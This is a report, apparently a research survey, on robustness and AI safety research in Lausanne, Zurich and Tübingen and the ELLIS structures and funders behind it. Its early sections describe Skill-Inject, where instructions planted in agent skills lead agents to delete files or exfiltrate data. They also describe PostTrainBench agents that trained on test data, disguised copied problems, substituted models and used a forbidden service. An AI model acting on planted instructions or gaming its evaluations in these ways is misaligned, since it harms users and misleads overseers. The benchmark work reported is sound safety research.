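Agent skills are a common product that raises this problem. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent a specialised job such as making presentations. People install skills written by strangers, much as they install software. In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out that defences like CaMeL fit skills poorly, because the agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. A planner can't learn the steps from the user's request alone, so it would have to read the skill, which is untrusted text.

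The benchmark has 23 skills and 202 combinations of a planted instruction and a user's task. In 76 of them, the instruction is one that no agent should follow, such as deleting the user's files. In the other 126, the right response depends on context. For example, one planted instruction tells the agent to back up every presentation to a certain server, which could be company policy or theft. The team ran these cases under three sets of standing rules, which approved the action, forbade it or didn't mention it. An agent can fail the user by skipping an approved backup or fail on security by making a forbidden one.

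When the rules did not mention the action, agents followed the context-dependent instructions at rates from 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 79% for Gemini 3 Flash. Rules that forbade the action generally helped but did not stop the attacks. Agents also followed many of the plainly harmful instructions, at single-attempt rates from 8.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Neither size nor general ability reliably predicted which models would resist. All the models date from early 2026 or before, so today's agents may do better or worse.

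Schmotz and colleagues also asked language models to screen the skills before use. The models approved between 88% and 99% of the clean skills and caught most of the tampered ones, but many also rejected skills whose extra instruction the rules explicitly allowed. They seem to have reacted to suspicious wording rather than to whether the action was permitted. The researchers recommend giving each skill only the permissions it needs and checking for authorisation before any action that affects the outside world. This keeps something like CaMeL's policies but not its fixed plan.

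### PostTrainBench: agents that break the rules unprompted

Andriushchenko's Tübingen group also studies agents that are not under attack. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can carry out post-training, the stage of AI development that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant.

An agent receives a small raw model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one graphics processor. It may use any method, but it may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. There are four raw models and seven tests, which make 28 combinations, and the tests cover subjects from school mathematics to health advice. A language model checks for cheating, and a run that breaks the rules receives the raw model's score.

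The overall score gives more weight to tests on which progress is hard. Each test's weight is proportional to 1/(s − b), where b is the raw models' average score and s is the average score of their developers' post-trained versions. The developers' post-training raised the average from 1.5% to 85.0% on a test of calling software functions, and from 1.7% to 29.2% on competition mathematics. One point in mathematics therefore counts about three times as much as one point in function calling.

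The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the raw models and 51.1% for the developers' own versions. The raw models reached 18.1% without any training when their prompts included a few worked examples, so much of the agents' gain may have come from teaching models to answer in the expected format. On narrow targets, though, agents sometimes beat the developers. One trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89% on function calling, where Google's own version scored 67%. The agent could ignore the many other purposes Google had been training for.

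An audit found 23 violations by five agents. Most involved training on test questions, and in one case the agent had renamed functions, apparently to disguise copied problems. Another agent submitted a ready-made assistant after its own training failed. A third noted early in its run that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's service, but did so more than four hours later, after repeated failures. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

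Claude Opus 4.6 was flagged most often, in 12 of 84 runs. The researchers suggest that more capable agents are better at finding loopholes, but their results only partly support this, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no violations.

Researchers quickly began using the benchmark. According to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Teaching AI to Improve AI* (2026), it won the best paper award at a workshop on self-improving AI. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that have since raised scores on it, and *TrainExplorer* (2026) uses it to compare newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Rank and colleagues wanted to track how close AI is to automating AI research, partly because of the risks, but the benchmark now also serves as a target for people trying to automate that research.

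### Which of these papers join the cities?

The table shows where the authors of each paper worked when they wrote it.

| Subject | Paper | Cities in the network | Main partners elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Chao and colleagues | Lausanne, Zurich | University of Pennsylvania, Sony AI |
| Hidden-trigger contest | Rando and colleagues | Lausanne, Zurich | University of Twente, Georgia Institute of Technology |
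| Secret-keeping contest | Debenedetti and colleagues | Zurich | CISPA, Microsoft |
| AgentDojo | Debenedetti and colleagues | Zurich | Invariant Labs |
| CaMeL | Debenedetti, Tramèr and colleagues | Zurich | Google |
| Design patterns for agents | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Lausanne, Zurich | Invariant Labs, IBM, Google and others |
| Skill-Inject | Schmotz and colleagues | Tübingen | Snyk |
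| PostTrainBench | Rank and colleagues | Tübingen | Thoughtful Lab |

Three of the eight papers have authors in two of the cities, Lausanne and Zurich in each case, and none has authors in all three. Earlier, the main shared work on image classifiers was between Lausanne and Tübingen. The shift follows the moves of Croce and Debenedetti.

The Lausanne–Zurich link is also weaker than it looks from the three papers. Ana-Maria Creţu is the only EPFL author on the design patterns paper, and she worked on none of the earlier benchmarks. The other two papers came out in April 2024, and Croce and Andriushchenko, who worked on both, have since left EPFL.

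Tübingen's newer work has personal ties to Zurich that the table doesn't show. Luca Beurer-Kellner helped build AgentDojo in Zurich, and had moved to the security company Snyk by the time he worked on Skill-Inject with Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko. Andriushchenko commented on a draft of the AgentDojo paper while he was still in Lausanne.

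## What do ELLIS structures contribute to these exchanges?

Most of the network's moves and joint papers began with people who already knew one another. ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, tries to create such contacts. The name covers a society of researchers, local units, a PhD programme, research programmes on particular subjects, and separate institutes such as the one in Tübingen, where four of the network's eight group leaders hold posts. That institute has probably changed the network more than the rest of ELLIS has, because it can offer jobs.

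### The society and its local units

Leading European researchers proposed ELLIS in an open letter in 2018, according to ELLIS (2022). By 2025 it had more than 1,800 members, 42 local units in 17 countries, and two institutes, in Tübingen and Finland, according to its *Information for Applicants* (2025).

Members can hold the senior rank of Fellow or Scholar, and rank affects who may supervise ELLIS students. Two ordinary Members cannot share a student unless one of them is "unit faculty", someone the director of a local unit has appointed to recruit students. Hein is a Fellow, according to the University of Tübingen, and EPFL lists Flammarion as an ordinary Member, so the rules would let them supervise an ELLIS student together.

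Each local unit brings together the ELLIS researchers at one site. The Lausanne unit dates from 2020 and has 37 members, according to a May 2026 profile (ELLIS, 2026). Its director is Pascal Frossard, who supervised Moosavi-Dezfooli's doctorate on adversarial examples. Most of the unit's work is on other subjects, including cancer treatment, drug discovery and climate models.

The ETH AI Center is the ELLIS unit in Zurich. It works with its counterpart at EPFL on the Swiss AI Initiative, which produced Apertus, an open language model. The initiative is a national project that the two institutes could have started without a European network. Tübingen also has an ELLIS unit, which is separate from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, though the two have organised events together.

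### How does the PhD programme work?

The PhD programme is the part of ELLIS designed to move people between countries. It started in September 2020. ELLIS's *Guidelines for the PhD Admission Process* and the information for applicants describe a yearly cycle:

1. In October, applicants submit a single application, in which they choose research areas and the advisors they would like to work with.
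2. In November and December, a pool of experts reviews the applications and draws up a shortlist.
3. From January to mid-February, individual advisors interview people from the shortlist.
4. From late February, advisors with open positions make offers. They tell ELLIS by 1 May who has accepted.
5. By mid-September, the student and the main advisor find a second advisor, and all three sign a letter of intent.
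6. During the doctorate, the student spends at least six months with the second advisor, in one visit or several.

The main advisor's institution hires the students, a university awards the degree, and the advisors have to find at least three years of funding. ELLIS itself offers only small travel grants. If the university rejects a student, the student also loses the ELLIS place.

The second advisor joins only after the main advisor has hired the student, so a laboratory in Tübingen can recruit through ELLIS without a partner abroad in mind. The rules then require it to find one, but the student and the main advisor choose whom to ask and may well ask somebody they already know.

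Students who already work with a suitable ELLIS researcher and have a first-author paper at a leading venue can also join by nomination at any time of year. Because ELLIS did not bring these students to their laboratories, counting ELLIS students in the three cities would overstate how many people the programme attracted there.

ELLIS (2026) reported in June that about 4,500 people registered for the latest round and 2,111 completed their applications. The programme admitted 121 of them, about one in 17, and now has about 500 students. About 27 of the new students (22%) listed robust and trustworthy machine learning as an interest, but they could name several interests, so it may not be the main subject for all of them. The round's 231 advisors came from about 200 institutions, so probably only a few of the 27 will join one of the network's groups.

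### Why can't Lausanne and Zurich share a student?

The programme has three tracks, and 83% of its students are on the academic one. On this track, the two advisors must work at academic institutions in different countries. An exchange between England and Scotland does not count.

Tübingen is in Germany, so an advisor there can share a student with one in Lausanne or Zurich. Advisors in Lausanne and Zurich cannot share a student on this track because both cities are in Switzerland. ELLIS's *PhD & Postdoc Program Details* explains that the other two tracks allow partners in the same country, but one requires a company and the other an advisor from a field unrelated to AI. An EPFL student could work with a company's laboratory in Zurich, for example. Flammarion and Tramèr are both professors of machine learning, so they could not share a student on any of the three tracks.

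The Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems also arranges joint doctorates and has the same gap. The table compares what the two schemes permit with the moves that researchers who specialize in adversarial attacks have made.

| Pair of cities | ELLIS academic track | Max Planck ETH Center | Specialists in attacks who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tübingen and Lausanne | Allowed | Not covered | Andriushchenko, Croce |
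| Tübingen and Zurich | Allowed | Covered | None |
| Lausanne and Zurich | Not allowed | Not covered | Moosavi-Dezfooli, Tramèr, Debenedetti |

More robustness researchers moved between Lausanne and Zurich than between any other pair of cities, although it is the only pair that neither joint doctorate scheme serves. If joint doctorates were the main reason for moving, the most moves should be between Tübingen and Zurich, which both schemes serve. Five people are too few to prove much, and Tramèr and Moosavi-Dezfooli had left Lausanne before the ELLIS programme began, but the pattern suggests that researchers do not need the schemes to move. Lausanne and Zurich are about two hours apart by train, and researchers there can work together without a formal exchange.

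The Lausanne unit's record fits the country rule. Since 2020 it has mentored more than 30 doctoral students and postdocs in the programme, and its profile lists ten places where their other advisors work, including Tübingen but not Zurich. That averages about three people per place across all areas of machine learning, so the programme can have produced only a few pairs between Lausanne and Tübingen.

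### Which of the moves went through ELLIS?

Zhijing Jin did her doctorate jointly in Tübingen and Zurich through the ELLIS PhD programme. In an interview with ELLIS (2024), she said that she could not have developed her research on causality and language without the two supervisors the programme had connected her with. A travel fund from ELISE, an EU project that supported the programme, covered the costs of her stay in Zurich.

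The interview also advertised the programme, and Jin had unusually close ties to it because her main supervisor, Bernhard Schölkopf, co-founded ELLIS. She was also affiliated with the Max Planck ETH Center, so she might have gone to Zurich without ELLIS. But the programme served its purpose by finding her a supervisor with expertise that Schölkopf lacked.

Andriushchenko cannot have moved to Lausanne through the programme, because he started his doctorate around the middle of 2019, more than a year before the programme existed. His thesis names Flammarion as its only director. Google and Open Philanthropy supported the work with fellowships, according to ELLIS (2025). The same announcement describes Jin as co-supervised through the ELLIS programme but does not describe Andriushchenko that way.

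He may still have joined the programme later by nomination. He was an ELLIS Member by 2025, and the programme's graduates become members, although other researchers can too. Even if he did join, he was already working in Lausanne with his former Tübingen colleagues by then.

Croce began his doctorate in 2017, before ELLIS existed. His CV lists Hein as his only supervisor and includes no ELLIS programme, though it may be incomplete. Croce had little need of an introduction to Flammarion, because the two had already written four papers together by the time he became a postdoc in Lausanne in October 2023.

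Steffen Schneider's joint doctorate in Lausanne and Tübingen is harder to classify. ELLIS presented his project on its website, and his two supervisors, Matthias Bethge and Mackenzie Mathis, were the kind of cross-border pair the programme requires. But he started in 2019, too early for the programme to have arranged the doctorate. Schneider (2024) recalls in his thesis, *Robust machine learning for neuroscientific inference*, that he first met Mathis on a short visit to her laboratory. ELLIS may therefore have adopted a partnership that already existed.

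Maximilian Müller, a doctoral student of Hein's who works on robustness and on detecting unfamiliar inputs, did join the programme. According to Müller's website, his co-supervisor is Gergely Neu. Neu works in Barcelona, where Müller had earlier taken a master's degree, so the choice may also have followed an existing contact. Müller has also worked with Lausanne, joining Andriushchenko, Croce, Hein and Flammarion to write the 2023 paper on why trained networks generalise. His ELLIS exchange linked Tübingen to Barcelona, while his link to Lausanne came from Hein's existing collaborators.

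ELLIS could have helped researchers exchange ideas or hear about jobs, which a CV would not show. In 2021, for instance, its Lausanne unit held a meeting for doctoral students and postdocs with several other units, including Tübingen's. But Andriushchenko, Croce, Flammarion and Hein had already published Square Attack by then.

### Who runs the ELLIS programme on robustness?

One of ELLIS's 16 research programmes, Robust Machine Learning, covers the network's subject, but researchers outside EPFL, ETH Zurich and Tübingen run it. ELLIS dates the programme to January 2019 and lists three workshops, held in Espoo (next to Helsinki) in September 2023, Helsinki in June 2024 and Oxford in July 2024. The Oxford workshop was about language models.

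The ELLIS website for the 2024 workshops lists 11 organisers (ELLIS, 2024). Eight were at Oxford, two at Aalto University in Espoo and one in Amsterdam, so none was in Lausanne, Zurich or Tübingen.

Part of the reason may be that the programme uses "robustness" more broadly than the network does. It covers principles, measurement and verification, with applications in health, environmental science, vehicles and industrial control. For example, a hospital model can fail without an attack if a new scanner produces slightly different images.

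The organisers offered funding to students and early-career researchers from anywhere in Europe, so people from the three cities may well have attended. In 2025 Croce, a specialist in attacks, moved to Aalto, one of the programme's two main sites. But ELLIS lists no workshop after 2024, so it is unclear how active the programme still is.

### What did the ELLIS Institute Tübingen change?

The ELLIS Institute Tübingen has its own money, most of it from the Hector Foundation, which SAP co-founder Hans-Werner Hector set up. In December 2020 the foundation pledged up to 100 million euros over ten years for research fellowships in Tübingen (ELLIS, 2020). In January 2022 it signed a funding agreement with the state of Baden-Württemberg for 100 million euros over ten years, presumably the same money. The state added 25 million euros and agreed to provide the building and administration, according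 to Cyber Valley's *First ELLIS Institute in Tübingen gets go-ahead*.

The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Top European location for artificial intelligence* reports that the institute started on 1 July 2023 with Schölkopf as scientific director. Its first four group leaders, among them Brendel and Geiping, joined that autumn. The plan was to recruit up to 15, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *First Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen gGmbH as Hector-Endowed Fellows*. If the foundation's money were spread evenly over ten years and 15 groups, each group would get about 670,000 euros a year.

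The institute fills these posts through open competition. For the round that closed in December 2025, candidates sent a research statement of up to three pages, a CV and references. Reviewers were then scheduled to read the applications in January and February, candidates to give talks in Tübingen around the start of March, and the institute to decide in April.

The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Principal Investigator Positions (m/f/d) as Hector Endowed Fellows* advertised posts with an initial term of six years, no teaching, and money for staff and equipment. Successful candidates would become ELLIS Fellows or Scholars and could hold a second appointment at MPI-IS, which has a route to a permanent post. The most senior could become professors at the University of Tübingen instead.

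A young researcher can build a group quickly on these terms. Andriushchenko had personal reasons to return to Tübingen, but he also needed a post there, and the institute created one. The institute also brought in Abdelnabi, who had no earlier career link with any of the three cities. Without it, the network would probably have fewer people in Tübingen working on AI agent safety.

The institute deserves less credit for Brendel, who had been a group leader at MPI-IS for more than a year before he joined. It also did not set out to gather specialists in robustness. Its call for applications is open to every area of machine learning. Maximilian Dax, whom it recruited at the same time as Andriushchenko and Abdelnabi, develops methods for physics and other sciences.

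Some of the funding is also tied to the researcher. In January 2026, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen announced a $1 million grant from Coefficient Giving for Maksym Andriushchenko's research on AI safety (*PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving*, 2026). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had helped fund his doctorate in Lausanne. He might have won such a grant at another institution.

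ELLIS institutes can also draw people away from the three cities. Croce applied for his post in Finland partly because of the new ELLIS institute there, according to *The research puzzle* from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology. He mentioned its computing power and long-term plans.

### How does the Max Planck ETH Center compare?

The Max Planck ETH Center opened in 2015, three years before ELLIS, so Tübingen and Zurich already had a formal exchange. The centre requires a stay at the second location twice as long as the ELLIS minimum, so it offers a closer tie for students who want to work in these two cities. ELLIS offers a much wider choice of partners, including Lausanne.

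Group leaders in Tübingen use both schemes to recruit students. Geiping recruits students in machine learning security through ELLIS, the Max Planck ETH Center and the International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems, a local doctoral school. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen lists the same three routes for its group leaders, plus a newer Max Planck scheme with fully funded places. Because applicants can reach the same professor by several routes, it may be impossible to tell which scheme led to a student's later move to Zurich. Jin, for example, belonged to two schemes at once.

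### ELSA and Switzerland's access to EU money

ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, is closer to the network's subject than the ELLIS programme on robustness is. The EU funded it from 2022 to 2025 as a network of research institutions, and it helped expand the ELLIS PhD programme. Mario Fritz of CISPA, the security research centre in Saarbrücken, coordinated it.

Fritz supervised Abdelnabi's doctorate at CISPA, and CISPA researchers worked with the ETH group on the report about the 2024 secret-keeping contest. ELSA was therefore centred among people the Zurich and Tübingen groups knew, though not in any of the three cities. Hein, Croce and Andriushchenko had also worked in Saarbrücken, but they left several years before ELSA began, so ELSA cannot explain their ties.

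ELSA began while Switzerland was largely shut out of EU research funding. In May 2021 the Swiss government broke off talks on a wider treaty with the EU. The EU then treated Switzerland as a non-associated country in Horizon Europe, its 2021–2027 research programme. Researchers at EPFL and ETH could still join many European projects, but the Swiss government had to pay for their part. They could not lead those projects or hold new grants at a Swiss institution from the European Research Council, which funds individual researchers' groups.

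The exclusion did not stop these exchanges. Tramèr took up his post at ETH in 2022, and Croce moved to EPFL in 2023. Jin went to Zurich in 2023 and could use EU travel money because ELISE belonged to Horizon 2020, the previous EU programme, in which Switzerland had taken full part. ELSA came under the newer rules, as did ELIAS, the EU project that now supports the PhD programme.

The exclusion may still have led researchers to turn down Swiss posts because they came without access to European grants, and may have kept joint projects from being proposed. A list of people who moved would not show either effect. The Swiss government paid for substitutes, which limited the financial loss but did not let Swiss institutions lead European projects.

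ELLIS is not an EU body, so Swiss researchers stayed in it throughout. The Lausanne unit remained in the network, and Swiss professors could still share students with colleagues in Germany. For Lausanne, which the Max Planck ETH Center does not cover, this may have been one of the more useful things ELLIS did in those years.

Researchers in Switzerland regained access to most Horizon Europe competitions in the 2025 round. In November 2025 Switzerland and the EU signed an agreement that backdated full association with the programme to the start of that year. EPFL and ETH can now lead a successor to ELSA and receive EU money for it directly. Such a project could pay for joint work between Lausanne and Zurich if it also had partners in other countries. However, the ELLIS academic track still doesn't allow the two schools to share a student.

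## How far has European robustness research concentrated in the three cities, and why?

Somebody who says that Europe's robustness research has concentrated in Lausanne, Zurich and Tübingen could mean that most of it happens there. Or they could mean only that the three cities do more of it than their general strength in machine learning would predict. A simple ratio tests the second claim:

Q = r / m,

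where r is the three cities' share of Europe's robustness researchers and m is their share of all Europe's machine learning researchers. If the cities had 20% of both groups, Q would be 1, and they would be strong in robustness only because they are strong in machine learning generally. If they had 40% of the robustness researchers and 20% of the rest, Q would be 2. They would then specialise in robustness without having a majority of it.

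Nobody appears to have measured what share of European robustness research comes from the three cities. There seem to be no public city-by-city counts of European robustness papers at the leading machine learning and security conferences, or of citations to those papers. The network has eight group leaders, but there is no European total to compare them with. The available evidence consists of national paper counts, data on AI workers, a prize and lists of grants.

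### What do the paper counts rule out?

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Adversarial machine learning*, which covers English-language papers from 2019 to 2024, comes closest to a direct count. China had 8,984 papers and the United States had 6,064. The UK led Europe with 1,405, followed by Germany with 905. Switzerland was not in the top ten, so it had at most 641, the number for Singapore in tenth place.

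No European organisation was among the ten with the most papers. Wuhan University came tenth with 204, so ETH, EPFL, the University of Tübingen and the Max Planck Society had at most 204 each, and at most 816 together even if they wrote none jointly. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen opened too late to add many. The UK alone had far more than 816, so the three cities almost certainly did not produce most of Europe's papers on the subject.

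Paper counts are a poor measure of influence, because the AutoAttack paper counts the same as a paper proposing any of the defences it broke. The Emerging Technology Observatory also counts a smaller set of highly cited papers, of which the UK had 218 and Germany 136. The tenth-ranked organisation had 47, so the same four institutions had at most 47 each, or 188 together. That maximum is close to the UK's total, but the true figure may be much lower.

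### Why figures on AI workers don't settle it

Studies of where AI professionals live cover far more people, but they do not count robustness researchers separately. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the Berlin think tank Interface, used the public career profiles of about 1.6 million people worldwide. Germany had more than 17,000 AI researchers and engineers in September 2025, including over 3,000 in Munich and 2,850 in Berlin. Interface also names Frankfurt and Stuttgart as growing centres, but not Tübingen.

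A small research field would be hard to detect in such data. If each of the network's five Tübingen groups had 20 members, together they would make up about 0.6% of Germany's total. Interface sorted the profiles with a language model that categorized 80% of a test sample correctly, so sorting errors alone could obscure a group that size.

The figures are more useful for estimating m, the cities' general strength. Stanford's 2026 AI Index ranked Switzerland first worldwide in 2025, with more than 110 AI researchers and inventors per 100,000 people, according to Swissinfo's *In AI arms race, Swiss neutrality is double-edged sword*. Interface uses a wider definition that includes many software and data jobs, and ranks Ireland ahead of Switzerland. On either measure, Switzerland has a lot of AI talent for its size, so a large number of robustness researchers there would not by itself show that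 the country specialises in robustness.

Reports also differ somewhat on whether Europe is gaining or losing AI workers. Euronews (2026) described Germany and Switzerland as attracting AI professionals from nearby countries while losing others to the US and the UK. In Interface's newer data, more AI workers moved from the US to Europe than the other way, for the first time in years. Neither trend favours the three cities in particular.

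### The ELLIS PhD Award

Both main winners of the 2025 ELLIS PhD Award trained in the three cities. Andriushchenko won for his EPFL thesis, and Zhijing Jin for a doctorate she did jointly in Tübingen and Zurich. One of the two runners-up, Siwei Zhang, was also from ETH. ELLIS normally gives two awards a year, one to a woman and one to a man.

ELLIS lists 21 winners and runners-up since 2019, and seven of them trained in Lausanne, Zurich or Tübingen. One of the seven was among the first twelve people honoured, and the other six were among the nine honoured since 2023.

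However, the award is open to any European dissertation in AI, and few of these seven were about robustness. Zhang studied how to capture human movement in three dimensions, and Anastasiia Koloskova of EPFL studied how to train a model across many computers. Only Andriushchenko's thesis was mainly about deliberate attacks. The next closest was by Robert Geirhos, who won in 2023 for a thesis from Tübingen. He found that image classifiers often recognise an object by its texture, whereas people rely on its shape, and that the classifiers are prone to shortcut learning.

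The University of Amsterdam has also had three winners, the same number as ETH and Tübingen each have if Jin is counted for both. The award is therefore decent evidence that the three cities train excellent machine learning researchers, but very weak evidence about where robustness research is concentrated.

### Who won Schmidt Sciences' grants?

Grants for AI safety research are closer to the subject. In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences chose 27 projects to share $10 million, an average of about $370,000 each, according to its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). It later funded 20 more projects on models that reason at length before answering.

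Several of the network's leaders have awards from this programme:

- Hein, at the University of Tübingen, and Geiping are investigating why AI systems become less safe when they run for a long time.
- Flammarion, at EPFL, is developing automated judges of whether AI agents behave safely, and strict tests of how accurate and robust those judges are.
- Tramèr is designing protections against prompt injection and a programming framework to standardise them, according to Schmidt Sciences.

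Three of the 27 project titles in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* match these descriptions. That is a large share for three European cities in a worldwide programme that includes Princeton, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* also lists Andriushchenko and Mrinmaya Sachan, the ETH professor who co-supervised Jin, as well as Croce (now in Finland), Yarin Gal (Oxford) and Thilo Hagendorff (Stuttgart). That makes at least nine people in the programme who work in Europe. Six of them are in Lausanne, Zurich or Tübingen, though one of the six, Sachan, leads none of the network's groups.

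Six out of nine is twice the cities' share of the ELLIS awards, so using the two shares as rough stand-ins for r and m gives a Q of about 2. That is the best sign that the cities specialise in this kind of work, but it depends on nine people whom one American funder chose. The funder's subject is also broader than robustness, and Hein and Geiping's project received two of the awards.

### Where else in Europe do people work on robustness?

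Saarbrücken is the clearest rival. Hein's group was there before it moved to Tübingen, and CISPA has stayed strong in the subject since he left. Abdelnabi did her best-known research, on indirect prompt injection, in Saarbrücken with Mario Fritz and Thorsten Holz. AgentDojo and CaMeL, two of Zurich's best-known projects, address the problem that she and her colleagues described.

CISPA also led the EU's ELSA network. According to CISPA, the EU contributed about 7.5 million euros, and the UK and Switzerland another 2.5 million. ELLIS Unit Modena's *ELSA Network Expands with Fifteen New Members* reported that the network grew from 26 institutions and companies to more than 40. ELSA (2026) lists a full term of September 2022 to August 2026 and more than 200 publications, 80% of them at leading venues.

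The original 26 partners were spread widely. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists two in Zurich, one in Lausanne and none in Tübingen, though a Tübingen institute could have taken part through a parent body registered in another city. Cagliari, in Sardinia, had two, and others were in Genoa, Helsinki, Stockholm, Oxford and London. The list shows that the EU could assemble a large project on the network's subject with most of the partners outside the three cities. It does not measure where the best work happens, because a consortium has political reasons to include many countries.

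Cagliari is on the list because Battista Biggio's group there was working on attacks long before the network formed. In 2013 the group and partners in Germany showed how to calculate changes that make a malicious PDF file look harmless to a classifier. The method follows the classifier's gradient, as later attacks on images do. Hein, Croce and Andriushchenko started publishing on robustness several years later, so the field did not begin in the three cities.

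Oxford's strength is harder to compare because its researchers define robustness more broadly. Schmidt Sciences gave fellowships to Oxford's Philip Torr and Christian Schroeder de Witt through another of its programmes, AI2050, according to the University of Oxford's *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* (2025). The 28 fellows chosen that year share more than $18 million, or about $640,000 each. A count based only on the trustworthy AI programme would leave out this money. Torr's group also hosted Ortiz-Jiménez on a visit from Lausanne.

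The main evidence for Imperial College London is that it hired Moosavi-Dezfooli, who had trained at the Swiss institutes and had already done his best-known work in Lausanne.

Bochum, in western Germany, has gained senior researchers from both Saarbrücken and Lausanne. The Max Planck Society's *Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy* dates the Bochum institute to May 2019, about when Andriushchenko arrived in Lausanne. Holz is now one of its directors, and CASA, a cybersecurity research cluster in Bochum, lists the intersection of computer security and machine learning among his interests. Carmela Troncoso, an EPFL professor who works on privacy, became a director in March 2025, according to the Max Planck Society's *Professeur associé (EPF Lausanne) Carmela Troncoso, PhD*. Neither belongs to the network, but both could easily hire the same students as its members.

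Croce has moved to Finland, and if his group there does well, the network will have helped create another centre of robustness research outside the three cities. According to HIIT, a computing institute in Helsinki, he is recruiting doctoral students and postdocs to study attacks on models that combine images with text, and wants to extend his work on benchmarks to generative AI.

Lausanne, Zurich and Tübingen have produced an unusual number of the standard tools for testing robustness, including AutoAttack, RobustBench, JailbreakBench and AgentDojo. This is a judgement from well-known examples, since nobody has counted how often researchers use each European group's tools. Given the rival groups elsewhere in Europe, it is implausible that most of the continent's robustness researchers work in these three cities.

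### Did posts or grants bring people in?

Group leaders came to the three cities mainly because institutions there offered them posts. Hein came for a Bosch chair, Tramèr for a professorship at ETH, and Andriushchenko and Abdelnabi for posts at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen.

Project grants mostly went to people who were already in the three cities. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supported robustness research because it hoped the results would make advanced AI safer. Good Ventures, a foundation, pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. The table compares Open Philanthropy's grants in Tübingen and Zurich with two in the United States.

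| Funder | Researchers | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Brendel, Tübingen | $590,000 over three years | Robustness |
| Open Philanthropy | Matthias Bethge, Tübingen | $575,000 | Adversarial robustness |
| Open Philanthropy | Hein, Tübingen | $300,000 over three years | Adversarial robustness |
| Open Philanthropy | Tramèr, Zurich | $130,000 | Benchmark for AI agents that write attacks |
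| Open Philanthropy | Rando and Tramèr, Zurich | $25,000 | Contest on hidden triggers |
| Good Ventures | Xin Chen and Tramèr, Zurich | $20,000 | Automated prompt injections |
| Open Philanthropy | Aditi Raghunathan, Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 over three years | Adversarial examples |
| Open Philanthropy | David Wagner, Berkeley | $330,000 over three years | Adversarial robustness |

The three Tübingen grants total $1,465,000, a large sum for one university town. But Hein's grant was about the same size as those at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, so the funder did not pay extra to work with him. Brendel's grant supported "early-career research" at the University of Tübingen, which suggests that he received it before he became a group leader at MPI-IS in 2022. He had been in Bethge's group since his doctorate, so the grant cannot have drawn him to Tübingen, though it may have helped him stay.

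In Tramèr's case, at least, the money followed the researcher. While he was a doctoral student at Stanford, Open Philanthropy gave the university $100,000 for research by him and his supervisor, Dan Boneh. The first reason it listed was that it considered Tramèr "a very strong PhD student". After he moved to Zurich, Open Philanthropy supported his work there. According to Good Ventures' *ETH Zürich — LLM Adversarial Attacks Benchmark* (2024), it recommended $130,000 in September 2024 for a benchmark, which matches the description of *AutoAdvExBench*.

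Grants still affect the size of a group. Hein's came to $100,000 a year, perhaps enough for one or two junior researchers, who have carried most of the network's collaborations between cities. The sums have grown. Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant to Andriushchenko was $1 million, and a 2026 call from Schmidt Sciences offered up to $5 million for a single project. With that much money a new leader can build a large group quickly, but first needs an institution to host it.

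Google has supported several people in the network. Besides Andriushchenko's doctoral fellowship, it gave Flammarion an award for research on trust and safety and Tramèr one for studying how language models can invade people's privacy. According to EPFL, Francesco D'Angelo, a doctoral student in Flammarion's lab, has since received a fellowship as well. But Google has also supported researchers outside the three cities. Google Research's *Google Academic Research Award Program recipients* lists both Tramèr and Lorenzo Cavallaro and Fabio Pierazzi of University College London, who work on defences against malware.

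The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropies, gave nothing to the three cities in the round described in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The eleven grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals, shared over $5 million and included Apollo Research and Faculty AI, both in London. It isn't clear whether anyone in the network applied. The British government has become a large funder too. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced support for 60 projects through a worldwide alignment programme, with total funding of £27 million.

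### Does computing power explain it?

The ETH Board, which oversees ETH Zurich and EPFL, set aside 20 million francs of public money for the Swiss AI Initiative from 2025 to 2028, according to PCtipp's *ETH Zürich und EPFL vertiefen Zusammenarbeit für die KI in der Schweiz*. The initiative also has 10 million hours of computing time on graphics processors. One AutoAttack run for RobustBench took 11.8 hours, so this would be enough for about 850,000 runs.

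Few of the network's main results needed anything like it, and RobustBench ran on servers the groups already had. The initiative's main purpose is also to build large models rather than attack them, and it began only in December 2023, too late to have caused the early collaboration between Lausanne and Tübingen.

Computing power may matter more in future, because research on AI agents and on training language models needs far more of it than research on small image classifiers. This need could just as easily lead researchers to leave the three cities as to move there, as Croce's move to Finland suggests.

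### Company offices in Zurich

Zurich has many more jobs at American AI companies than Lausanne or Tübingen. Google employs about 5,000 people there, its largest development site outside the United States, and Nvidia reportedly has more than 300, according to Blick's *400 Jobs*. Google's office probably helped the network at least once, by employing Tramèr before he joined ETH.

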